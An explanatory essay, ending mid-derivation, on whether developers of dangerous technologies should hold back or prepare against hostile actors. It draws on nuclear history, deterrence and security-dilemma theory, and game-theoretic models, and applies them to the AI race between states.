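# Restraint or preparation: how developers of dangerous technologies should treat hostile actors

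## What do restraint and preparedness mean, and who disagrees about them?

Restraint means choosing not to develop, test, deploy or speed up a dangerous technology when one could. Preparedness means building the capacity to deter, block or survive harm from an actor who does not show restraint. Scientists, companies and governments have argued for decades about how to weigh the two, over nuclear and biological weapons and more recently over advanced artificial intelligence. The choice is hardest for a developer who knows how to build something dangerous but not whether a rival is already building it.

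Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Britain, faced that choice in March 1940. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* explained that a uranium bomb was feasible and that they had no sign of anyone else having had the idea. But the theory had all been published, so Germany might well be working on the same weapon, and a plant for separating uranium could be small enough to escape notice. They suggested watching for German purchases of uranium and finding out where one Munich chemist was. It was also possible that nobody in Germany had connected separating uranium with a bomb, in which case a rumour might be enough to start a German scientist thinking.

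Frisch and Peierls recommended secrecy and an immediate start on production. They argued that no shelter would protect large numbers of people, so the best answer to a German bomb was the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late. They wanted Britain to make the bomb even if it never meant to attack with it, and they thought the likely civilian deaths might rule out such an attack.

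The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942, so Germany turned out not to be racing. The article still defends the American scientists who pushed for a bomb that year, given how little they knew about the German programme. Their decision was defensible even though the fear behind it was mistaken, which is roughly why people still draw opposite lessons from it.

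### The case for preparing and the case for holding back

People who put preparedness first worry more about preparing too little than too much. A country that arms against a rival who never comes has wasted money, but one that holds back while a rival is coming may get no second chance. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes American supporters of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, who held that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". On this view, a developer's good intentions offer no protection, because a hostile actor (a state, group or person willing to use a technology to harm or dominate others) does not share them.

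Some people make a stronger version of this argument about AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them before arguing against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because "breakout" is too easy. Aschenbrenner expected each party to be tempted to race ahead to a decisive lead and to fear the others doing so. Hunter Ash contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and the fear of retaliation keeps both sides from firing. Ash says that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has no way to retaliate.

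Advocates of restraint reply that the developer's own work is part of the danger. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had no German bomb to deter, but the Soviet Union stole secrets from it and so, according to the Bulletin article, got its own bomb earlier. In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union led in intercontinental missiles and called for a sprint to catch up, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. Both cases show well-informed people badly misjudging a rival when racing seemed most urgent, though they were chosen because they were mistakes and so cannot show how often such fears are wrong.

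*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) extends the case for restraint to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. A country that races to build AGI may lose, the race may set off a war, and the winner may lose control of the system. The last danger has little precedent in earlier arms races, because winner and loser would both suffer it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the racers' own premises. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then a rival has reason to use force before the race is over.

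Both readings of the nuclear story circulate in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* grants that the bomb brought the United States unparalleled influence, but notes that during the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even.

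### Kinds of restraint and kinds of preparation

Restraint is unilateral when a developer holds back regardless of what others do. Critics often have this version in mind. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (reported in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

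Restraint is conditional when a developer holds back only while some condition is met, most often that rivals hold back too. The condition can also be about whether the technology is known to be safe. In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

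Restraint is agreed when the parties accept common terms, as in a treaty, usually with verification, or ways to check that the others comply. It requires a partner willing to sign. Peter Quaranto, writing in 2026 for the Kroc Institute, a peace-studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, counted more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons and a small group of powerful countries against discussing one. Quaranto suggested that governments unwilling to commit to a treaty begin with voluntary steps, alone or in pairs.

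Preparation takes more varied forms. Deterrence tries to persuade an adversary not to act, and Gary Schaub (2009), in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, describes it as a comparison in the adversary's mind: the threat works if it makes defiance worth less than compliance. Suppose an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding and would then bring the attacker a gain *B*, while retaliation at a cost *C* follows with chance *q*. If holding back is worth *V*, a calculating attacker holds back when

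*pB* − *qC* < *V*.

Deterrence by denial lowers *pB* by making the attack less likely to succeed, or less useful if it does. Deterrence by punishment raises *qC* by making retaliation more painful or more certain. In an invented example, an attacker has an even chance of gaining 10 and an even chance of losing 8 to retaliation, and *V* is zero. The attack is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so it goes ahead. A defence that cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent lowers that value to −1, as does raising the loss from retaliation to 12.

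Denial and punishment are interchangeable in that calculation but quite different in practice. If the attacker goes ahead anyway, the threat of punishment has failed, but a defence is still useful. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, stresses that the power to deny both helps to stop an attack and affects the attacker's calculation beforehand.

A hedge is a capability that a developer holds in reserve in case others do not show the same restraint. The bomb that Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to have, and perhaps never use, was partly a hedge. Ash's claim about superintelligence implies that no hedge is possible there. That is open to question, since a government could keep the chips and researchers ready without training the system. But it would then have to start quickly enough to catch up with a rival that had cheated.

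Resilience is the capacity to take harm and recover. Frisch and Peierls asked for a modest form of it, squads with measuring instruments to keep people out of contaminated areas. In Jervis's account, resilience is a form of preparation that makes restraint less risky. A state that can survive being cheated need not arm at the first ambiguous sign of menace, because it can wait and see what the other side does. Opponents of a crash hydrogen-bomb programme likewise thought the American margin of safety was wide enough that the Soviet Union could take the lead without endangering the United States.

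Many real policies combine restraint and preparedness. Frisch and Peierls included secrecy, a counter-threat, a hedge and the detection squads in one short memorandum. Quaranto's essay appeals for cooperation but also allows for deterrence and for keeping AI capabilities away from rogue actors. The Bulletin article warns against imaginary races but insists on vigilance toward Russia and China. People tend to disagree about the proportions and about how much evidence of hostility to wait for.

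### Who is choosing, and against whom

Advice to hold back or to prepare means different things to a scientist, a company and a state. Scientists control their own labour, what they publish and whom they warn. Frisch and Peierls could keep their idea quiet and urge production of the bomb, but they had no power to order a plant built or decide what Britain did with the weapon. They also said they were not competent to judge its strategic value.

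A company controls what it builds, how fast it builds it, what it releases and how well it guards the rest. It can hedge, tighten its security and lobby, but it has no lawful way to retaliate against a foreign rival and little power to inspect one. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues quote. Meta can do a good deal to accelerate innovation, but slowing rivals is mostly a job for governments.

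A state can regulate companies, restrict exports, sign treaties, spy and threaten force, but it has limited control over its own future conduct. Leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, as Jervis points out, so even a sincere promise from a rival government leaves some reason to worry.

Rivals also differ in their motives. In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. A greedy state wants to expand even when it is safe, and the standard advice is to deter it. An insecure state arms because it expects an attack and would accept things as they are if it felt safe, but it can look just as hostile from outside. Arming against it may increase the fear that led it to arm. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe.

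Some states are both insecure and greedy. Glaser complained in a 1992 article that the usual models overlook these states, which might see a threat as a provocation and a concession as an opportunity.

Some groups are undeterred by threats of punishment, because they have no territory or population to lose or because their members accept death. Few groups fit that description completely, and many have leaders, money or sponsors that a government can threaten. Against those that do fit it, the defender must rely on denial and resilience.

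In 1940, Frisch and Peierls had little doubt about what sort of state Germany was, but they did not know what it was building. A developer today may be unsure both what sort of actor it faces and what that actor is building.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Both sides of the dispute borrow from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two games come up often. In each, two players separately decide whether to hold back or build, so there are four possible outcomes. The games differ only in how a player ranks these outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

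| Outcome for a player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| I build, the rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 |
| I hold back, the rival builds | 4 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In the arms version, each side ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as building alone, joint restraint, both building, and being left behind. Building is better whether the rival builds or holds back, so two players who reason correctly both build and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second.

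The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit alone. Here each player ranks joint restraint first and building alone second. (In some versions, the two middle ranks tie or change places.) A player who is sure the rival will hold back now wants to hold back too, while one who expects the rival to build still wants to build. Joint restraint and joint building are therefore both stable, meaning neither player gains by changing course alone.

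Even so, the hunters may fail to catch the stag if they doubt one another. Jervis notes that a hunter may fear that another doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party. Voicing that suspicion makes the problem worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect desertion.

How to prevent a race depends on which game the players are in. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, reassurance accomplishes nothing because a rival who fully trusts you still does better by building, so the payoffs have to change. In a stag hunt, the rival needs reassurance that you will hold back, and a loud commitment to racing destroys it.

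This is why people who agree on most of the facts about AI can still recommend opposite policies. Critics of a moratorium, as Roussel and colleagues describe them, hold that a state does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if a mutual halt would suit everyone. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, structured like a stag hunt. The two views differ in the top two rows of the table. If the winner would probably keep control of a superintelligent system and dominate everyone else, building alone ranks first. If the winner would run a serious risk of losing control and ruining everyone, joint restraint ranks first.

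Being left behind ranks last in both columns, so an argument about how terrible it would be to lose to China cannot establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the LessWrong post notes in a footnote. That prospect may still be a good reason to be nervous. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve without food that day is likely to go after the rabbit, even while preferring venison and trusting the others.

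The players may also rank the outcomes differently. A greedy state may put building alone first, while its frightened neighbour puts joint restraint first. Roussel and colleagues find a case in their model where the leading AI power prefers to pause, but the one behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. A group bent on mass killing fits neither column, because both columns rank joint restraint above both sides building. Such a group would rather have the weapon, even if its enemies had one too.

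*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, goes further and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict. In each game, the players move once, with two options and without seeing the other's move, whereas governments build up gradually and watch one another as they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a better model for the military budgets of rival states, since each player can punish or reward what the other did last time.

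## Does arming against a rival deter it or provoke it?

A government that sees a rival arming may back down, or it may arm in return. Jervis described both responses in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, war starts when an aggressor takes advantage of a state that looks weak. In the spiral model, it starts because a state looks threatening and frightens a rival that only wanted to be safe.

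A handout from a 2017 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, breaks each model into steps. In the deterrence model, a state first gives way to a demand, hoping to satisfy the other side. The other side believes that its threats worked, so it makes more demands and threats. Eventually the first state decides to stand firm and issues a warning. But the aggressor has seen it give way before and doesn't believe the warning, so it goes too far and sets off a war.

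In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, expecting better behaviour. Fear or anger instead leads the rival to widen its aims or become more willing to fight for them. The first state concludes that it was too mild and applies more pressure, which makes the rival even more belligerent. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way.

Someone who accepts the deterrence model will stand firm and arm, which under the spiral model starts the escalation that leads to war. Someone who accepts the spiral model will conciliate, which under the deterrence model leads to war by teaching an aggressor that threats work. Some rivals respond well to either approach, and others respond badly to both. The choice matters most when one approach would work and the other would make things worse.

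### How a spiral can start between peaceful states

According to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, made the familiar argument that arming against a peaceful rival wastes only money. The argument holds only if American arming would not have made a peaceful Soviet Union feel threatened.

As Jervis points out, states have fewer ways to protect themselves without alarming others than householders do, who can put bars on their windows and alarm only burglars. Leaders tend to overlook this difference. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that no country had reason to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression. The next year, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese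 border, Acheson said the Chinese would not intervene to defend themselves because they knew the United States was no threat to them. They did intervene, and American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility.

Glaser remarks in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that Jervis never quite explained why rational governments would spiral into mutual suspicion. A government that can't tell why its neighbour is arming has learned nothing new about the neighbour's motives, so it has no reason to become more suspicious. Glaser draws the missing explanation from the political scientist Andrew Kydd: a government becomes more suspicious if it thinks its neighbour may already know that the government poses no threat.

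In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour is greedy, and then the neighbour arms. A greedy neighbour would have armed anyway, while a peaceful one would arm only out of fear. If the government is certain that a peaceful neighbour would be afraid, its estimate stays at 20 per cent. If it thinks there is an even chance that a peaceful neighbour would feel safe, the estimate rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33 per cent. If it is as sure as Acheson was that a peaceful neighbour would feel safe, the estimate rises to 100 per cent. The neighbour may be making the same calculation about the government's arms.

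Other spirals involve no mistake about anyone's motives. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes a state that knows its measures will alarm others and expects them to respond, but has no other way to protect itself. Better understanding would have helped Acheson but not this state, which needs a different way to be safe. Whether a state has one depends largely on weapons and geography.

### When attack is easier than defence

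In Jervis's definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This covers two separate questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether, with the forces the two sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

The cost of defence determines whether an arms race dies down. Suppose 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attacking power. One side spends an extra $100 million, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and the race peters out after about $200 million in all. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the replies run to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, and the race stops only when somebody runs out of money. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Jervis's.)

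The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis, when it may lead a state that would much prefer peace to attack because it expects an attack and waiting for it would be too dangerous. Without that advantage, a frightened state can strengthen its defences, and its neighbours can do the same without endangering one another.

Jervis also asks whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Fortresses and fixed guns come close, as does Russia's broad railway gauge, which made an invasion harder to supply in either direction. If such weapons exist and work, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives them some warning.

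Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace. A missile that could survive an attack and hit a city in response therefore counted as defensive. Because a state that no longer feared retaliation would be free to attack, a system for shielding cities was considered offensive.

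Combining the two variables gives four cases. Jervis was writing about armies and missiles, and the last column extends his argument to decisions about whether to develop a technology.

| Case | What to expect | Closest example | What a developer who wants only safety can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage, and weapons look alike | Arms races and pressure to strike first; peaceful states behave like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it | Holding back is dangerous and building alarms rivals, so seek an agreement or a way to change the technology |
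| Defence has the advantage, but weapons look alike | A milder security dilemma; states have time to react | Most periods of history | Build less than the rival and wait for clearer evidence of a threat |
| Attack has the advantage, but weapons differ | Aggression may succeed, but states get some warning | Missile submarines, if navies became good at finding them | Build defences, watch for offensive work and be ready to respond to it |
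| Defence has the advantage, and weapons differ | Little danger; aggressors give themselves away by what they buy | Europe before 1914, as it really was; missile submarines that navies can't find | Build the defences and leave the offensive weapons alone |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders misjudged their weapons. They acted as if they were in the most dangerous of the four cases when they could have been in the safest.

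### Greedy rivals, insecure rivals and rivals that are both

Jervis's cases describe the situation two states are in, while Glaser focuses more on whether the rival is greedy, insecure or both. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) treats both motives as matters of degree. He avoids the usual word "expansionist" for greedy states because an insecure state may want territory too.

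The deterrence model fits a rival that is greedy and feels secure. In Glaser's account, it also assumes that this rival knows the defender is peaceful, that the two share few interests, and that a retreat on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all others. The spiral model fits a rival that is insecure and not greedy. Much as Jervis said, firmness suits the first kind of rival and reassurance suits the second.

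If a rival is both aggressive and afraid, neither arming nor restraint is safe. The defender has to deter an attack without adding to the rival's fear, which is usually a reason to avoid offensive forces. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even when a state adopts it alone. Advocates of restraint and advocates of preparedness could therefore support nearly the same policy in this case.

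Glaser also objects to treating the rival as a single decision-maker that learns or fails to learn. A defender's policy can change which faction has more influence in the rival government. Glaser cites research by Matthew Evangelista, who argued that West European advocates of non-offensive defence influenced Soviet civilian reformers and, through them, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces. A provocative build-up could presumably help hard-liners in the same way.

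The MIT handout adds that threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is testing whether others have noticed its aggression. An aggressor that sincerely believes it is the victim will see the same threats as an injustice. The handout also distinguishes concessions by whether they add to the rival's power. A state can change its mind after a symbolic concession, but if it hands its rival the means of conquest, the rival's aims may grow along with its abilities. Letting a rival take the lead in a decisive weapon would be this more dangerous kind of concession.

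### Britain and Germany before 1914

The First World War is the standard example of a spiral, and the Anglo-German naval race seems to fit well. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges this half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British weapon, but the British often forgot that their own fleet threatened German colonies and trade.

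Yet the rush to war in 1914 came from the armies. Submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected ships in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself when war broke out. On land, leaders remembered the short, decisive wars of Bismarck's time and thought that attack had the advantage. Both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew that the other believed it. The fighting soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. The contrast between the armies and navies is good evidence for the theory, because the same governments in the same crisis acted differently depending on whether they thought attack had the advantage.

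It is harder to say whether fear caused the First World War, and Jervis's 1988 article is more doubtful of this than his 1978 one. German leaders thought that time was against them, and not only because they believed in the offensive, so they might have chosen war even if they had understood how much trenches would help the defender. Britain could not safely let Germany win another European war, whatever Germany wanted. Jervis thinks the leaders would probably have held back had they known that the fighting would last four years. But that means they misjudged what the war would be like, whereas the spiral model concerns mistakes about the other side's motives.

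Historians who show that Germany deliberately provoked the war have not refuted the spiral model. As Glaser points out, they would also need to show that Germany wanted the war for reasons other than insecurity. Van Evera finds that Kaiser Wilhelm II wrongly expected other countries to give way to threats and did not grasp that Britain had a vital interest in keeping any one state from dominating the Continent. An aggressive ruler could have made both mistakes. Germany before 1914 seems to have been both insecure and greedy, and British officials were arguing at the time about which motive was stronger.

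### Germany in the 1930s

The lesson British leaders drew from 1914 was roughly the spiral model. They thought skilful conciliation could have prevented the war, so they were inclined to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. They also expected defence to dominate the next war as it had the last, which made a relaxed policy seem safe. Jervis considers this policy well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but Germany was not, and it put its money and attention into finding a way through fixed defences.

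France made the opposite choice after 1918. It kept a large army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, and Jervis suggests that this may have caused needless hostility during the 1920s. France may therefore have been too hard on the German government of that decade, and Britain may have been too soft on a later one. Because a rival's government can change, a correct judgement of the rival can go out of date in a few years.

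The 1930s, usually cited as proof of the deterrence model, support only part of it. Appeasement failed, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, as the model predicts. But Jervis thinks that firmness would have failed too, because Hitler preferred war to the concessions that peace would have required. Had Britain and France understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier, when the military balance favoured them and victory might have been fairly quick. On this reading, the main reason to arm in the 1930s was to help win the war.

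*Deterrence and Perception*, by Jervis, describes a disagreement in Britain among those who hoped to deter Hitler. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, held that a stable economy impressed potential aggressors more than the number of ships and battalions, so Britain should limit its military spending. Winston Churchill wanted a very large army. Neither side tried as hard as it could have to find out how Hitler saw the matter. He expected Britain to make peace once Poland had fallen, so a threat to enter the war was not enough to deter him. Britain needed to convince him that it would keep fighting after early defeats, and that would have been very hard to demonstrate in advance.

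### Was the Cold War a spiral?

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, returned to the subject after the Soviet archives had begun to open. If the Cold War was a security dilemma, the documents should show two governments that feared each other and would gladly have accepted the status quo. Jervis found a good deal of fear, but he did not find that both governments were satisfied with the status quo.

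Stalin took chances to expand in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly when he expected the West to resist strongly. He approved the North Korean attack of 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not fight, which is close to how wars begin in the deterrence model. The archives yielded no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe. But Soviet leaders believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so a promise to freeze the status quo had little appeal.

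During the Cold War, the United States would happily have frozen the political status quo, but American officials did not think this was possible while governments were falling and revolutions were breaking out in places that neither superpower controlled. They therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could, which looked no different from expansion to Soviet leaders. Jervis calls such a situation a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but reassurance can do little because no available arrangement would make them both feel safe.

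The arms race fits the spiral model better. From the mid-1960s both sides could retaliate after any attack, and Jervis finds that fear of falling behind drove them more than hope of gain. The Soviet army in Europe was larger than it needed to be and had the equipment and plans for an offensive. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States developed larger and more varied nuclear forces, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive posture would have served Soviet interests better, as Gorbachev eventually saw.

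Both models therefore describe part of the Cold War. More restraint could probably have made it cheaper and less dangerous, but Jervis doubts that even the best diplomacy could have ended it before the Soviet leadership changed its basic beliefs.

### Objections to the theory

A series of hostile moves and countermoves doesn't show that fear caused them. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly severe threats through the 1930s, ending with the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis argues that this exchange mostly revealed a conflict that was already there. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Anyone who blames a conflict on a spiral of tension still has to show that the two sides could have accepted each other's real aims.

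The political scientist Randall Schweller goes further, arguing that where there is a greedy state, there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its potential victims. Glaser disagrees because a state that wants only safety may be safer with more territory once it faces a greedy neighbour. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes this as a shift from the preferences of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. One greedy state can thus make peaceful ones behave in ways that frighten others. Schweller's objection still applies to cases like Hitler's, where the victims saw too little hostility in the aggressor's conduct.

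A more practical objection is that nobody can reliably measure the balance between attack and defence. European leaders overestimated the advantage of attack before 1914, and the French and British overestimated the advantage of defence before 1940. When Jervis wrote in 1978, experts had studied the 1973 Arab-Israeli war for several years and still could not say whether the new anti-tank missiles favoured attack or defence. The political scientist James Fearon also found that war has not been more frequent in the periods when the theory predicts it should be.

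One reply is that the theory should use leaders' beliefs about the balance, because leaders act on those beliefs. The theory can then still explain 1914, but it is less useful as a guide to policy, because a government would have to know what its rival believes as well as what the weapons can do. This is even harder with a new technology, since developers may have to choose before anyone has used it in a conflict.

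Telling defensive weapons from offensive ones is also difficult. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said that the answer depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Defences can also help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, and in 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would reconsider their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border against France. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary at the time of the disarmament talks, replied to sceptics like Madariaga that some weapons clearly fall on one side or the other, even if the line is blurred. Jervis agrees, and suggests asking whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defence, while accepting that it may serve both.

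Even a government with good defences may be unable to tell whether its rival is hostile. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, greedy and peaceful states alike will buy defensive weapons, so a state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. On this account, states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. This qualifies what Jervis says about the safest of the four cases, though a government that can reliably repel an attack has less need to know whether its rival wants to attack.

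Jervis is most troubled by the objection that leaders rarely know what kind of rival they face. A rival's intentions may remain unclear even after the event, when all the records are open. Recent scholarship on the Cuban missile crisis suggests that Nikita Khrushchev wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which makes his motive look offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Jervis concludes that whether the motive was offensive or defensive depends on how far back one traces the reasons.

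Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Threatening acts such as invasions and new weapons attract attention, while cooperative ones can pass almost unnoticed, as the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland did after 1945. This gives states a reason to be wary of their own alarm, but it doesn't show whether a particular rival is hostile, and underestimating a rival like Hitler does more harm than overestimating one.

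Jervis advises choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if a state's guess about its rival is wrong. The state should be firm enough that an aggressor sees no opportunity, and considerate enough of the other side's interests that a frightened rival can calm down. Jervis admits that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this. It is easiest when a developer can build protection that would be of little use in an attack. When the same work produces both defenses and weapons, preparing for an aggressor also gives a frightened rival more to fear.

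## How much trust does restraint require, and how can it be earned?

A government that doesn't know its rival's motives may still have a rough idea of how likely the rival is to hold back. In a stag hunt, it can also work out how likely is likely enough. Suppose each side values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between the two at 2, and holding back alone at 0. (The numbers are invented.)

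If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better bet when

4*p* > 2 + *p*,

or when *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should race, even though it would like joint restraint best of all.

The threshold is this high because the government has more to lose than to gain by holding back. If the rival races, the government gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it loses 2 through restraint. If the rival holds back, the government gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it gains only 1. It therefore needs odds of two to one that the rival will hold back. In general, if *L* is the loss from holding back alone and *G* is the gain from holding back together, the threshold is *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*). If racing were so dangerous to the racer that racing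 alone yielded 1 instead of 3, *G* would be 3 and the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

A hedge lowers the threshold by reducing *L*. If a reserve capability raises the payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2. But if the payoff from racing alone is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no level of trust is enough. Without the hedge, the expected payoff is 2 + 3*p* from racing and 4*p* from restraint, so racing is better for any probability *p*. Even with the hedge, the payoff from racing is 1 higher than from restraint whatever the rival does.

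In a stag hunt, a hedge can backfire if it looks offensive. Say the government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, just above the threshold of 67 per cent at which it should hold back too. It builds a hedge, the rival takes this for the start of a race, and the chance falls to 45 per cent. The hedge has lowered the government's threshold, but only to 50 per cent, so the government should now race. The rival's reaction may be justified, because a hedge that would let the government race faster makes it more dangerous for the rival to hold back alone. If the rival's worst payoff falls from 0 to −1, its own threshold rises from 67 to 75 per cent.

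### What a rival's behaviour reveals

A government's estimate of *p* depends partly on what kind of rival it thinks it faces, and it can revise that opinion by watching the rival. Suppose the government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is greedy and a 70 per cent chance that it is only frightened. It expects a greedy rival to arm 95 per cent of the time and a frightened one 80 per cent of the time.

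Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be greedy, and 285 of those would arm. Of the 700 frightened ones, 560 would arm. About 34 per cent of the 845 rivals that arm would therefore be greedy, so seeing the rival arm should only slightly raise the government's estimate of the chance that it is greedy, which starts at 30 per cent. Of the 155 that hold back, 15 would be greedy, so seeing the rival hold back should lower the estimate to about 10 per cent. Restraint is much better evidence than arming in this example, but the government will seldom see it because most frightened states arm too.

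This assumes that greedy rivals rarely pretend. If they held back as often as frightened ones, 20 per cent of the time, a government that saw restraint should keep its estimate that the rival is greedy at 30 per cent. If they held back half the time, 150 of the rivals showing restraint would be greedy and 140 would be frightened, so the government should raise its estimate to 52 per cent.

A greedy state has the most reason to hide its aims while it is weak but growing stronger. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the political scientist Brandon Yoder (2026) argues that such a state has to behave well for now, because stronger states could block its rise, but can act more freely later. In the early 2000s, China cooperated with American-led institutions. Some observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep its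 economy growing. China's conduct was therefore weak evidence of what it would do once it was stronger. The greediest states are easier to identify because they tend to reveal their aims at once, even if others then unite against them.

### Signals that cost something

To reassure a suspicious rival, a peaceful state needs to do something that a greedy state would not be willing to copy. Andrew Kydd worked out when such acts exist, in a model of two players who meet twice. A peaceful player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if it exploits the other, 1 if neither cooperates and 0 if the other exploits it. A hostile player has the top two payoffs the other way round, so it gets 3 for exploiting the other and 2 for cooperating. The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by a number *α*, which sets how much is at stake. Each player knows its own type and believes that the other is peaceful with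 probability *t*. (These payoffs come from a later experiment, but the reasoning is Kydd's.)

Suppose everyone expects peaceful players to cooperate at the first meeting and hostile ones to refuse. A hostile player that pretends to be peaceful gives up *α* at the first meeting, whatever the other player does. At the second meeting, it may be able to exploit a trusting player and get 3 instead of 1. The average gain from this is 2*t*, so a hostile player will pretend only if *α* is below 2*t*.

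A peaceful player that cooperates at the first meeting gains *α* if the other player is peaceful and loses *α* if it is hostile. It may also gain a cooperative partner at the second meeting, which is again worth 2*t* on average. Cooperating is worth the risk if *α*(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*.

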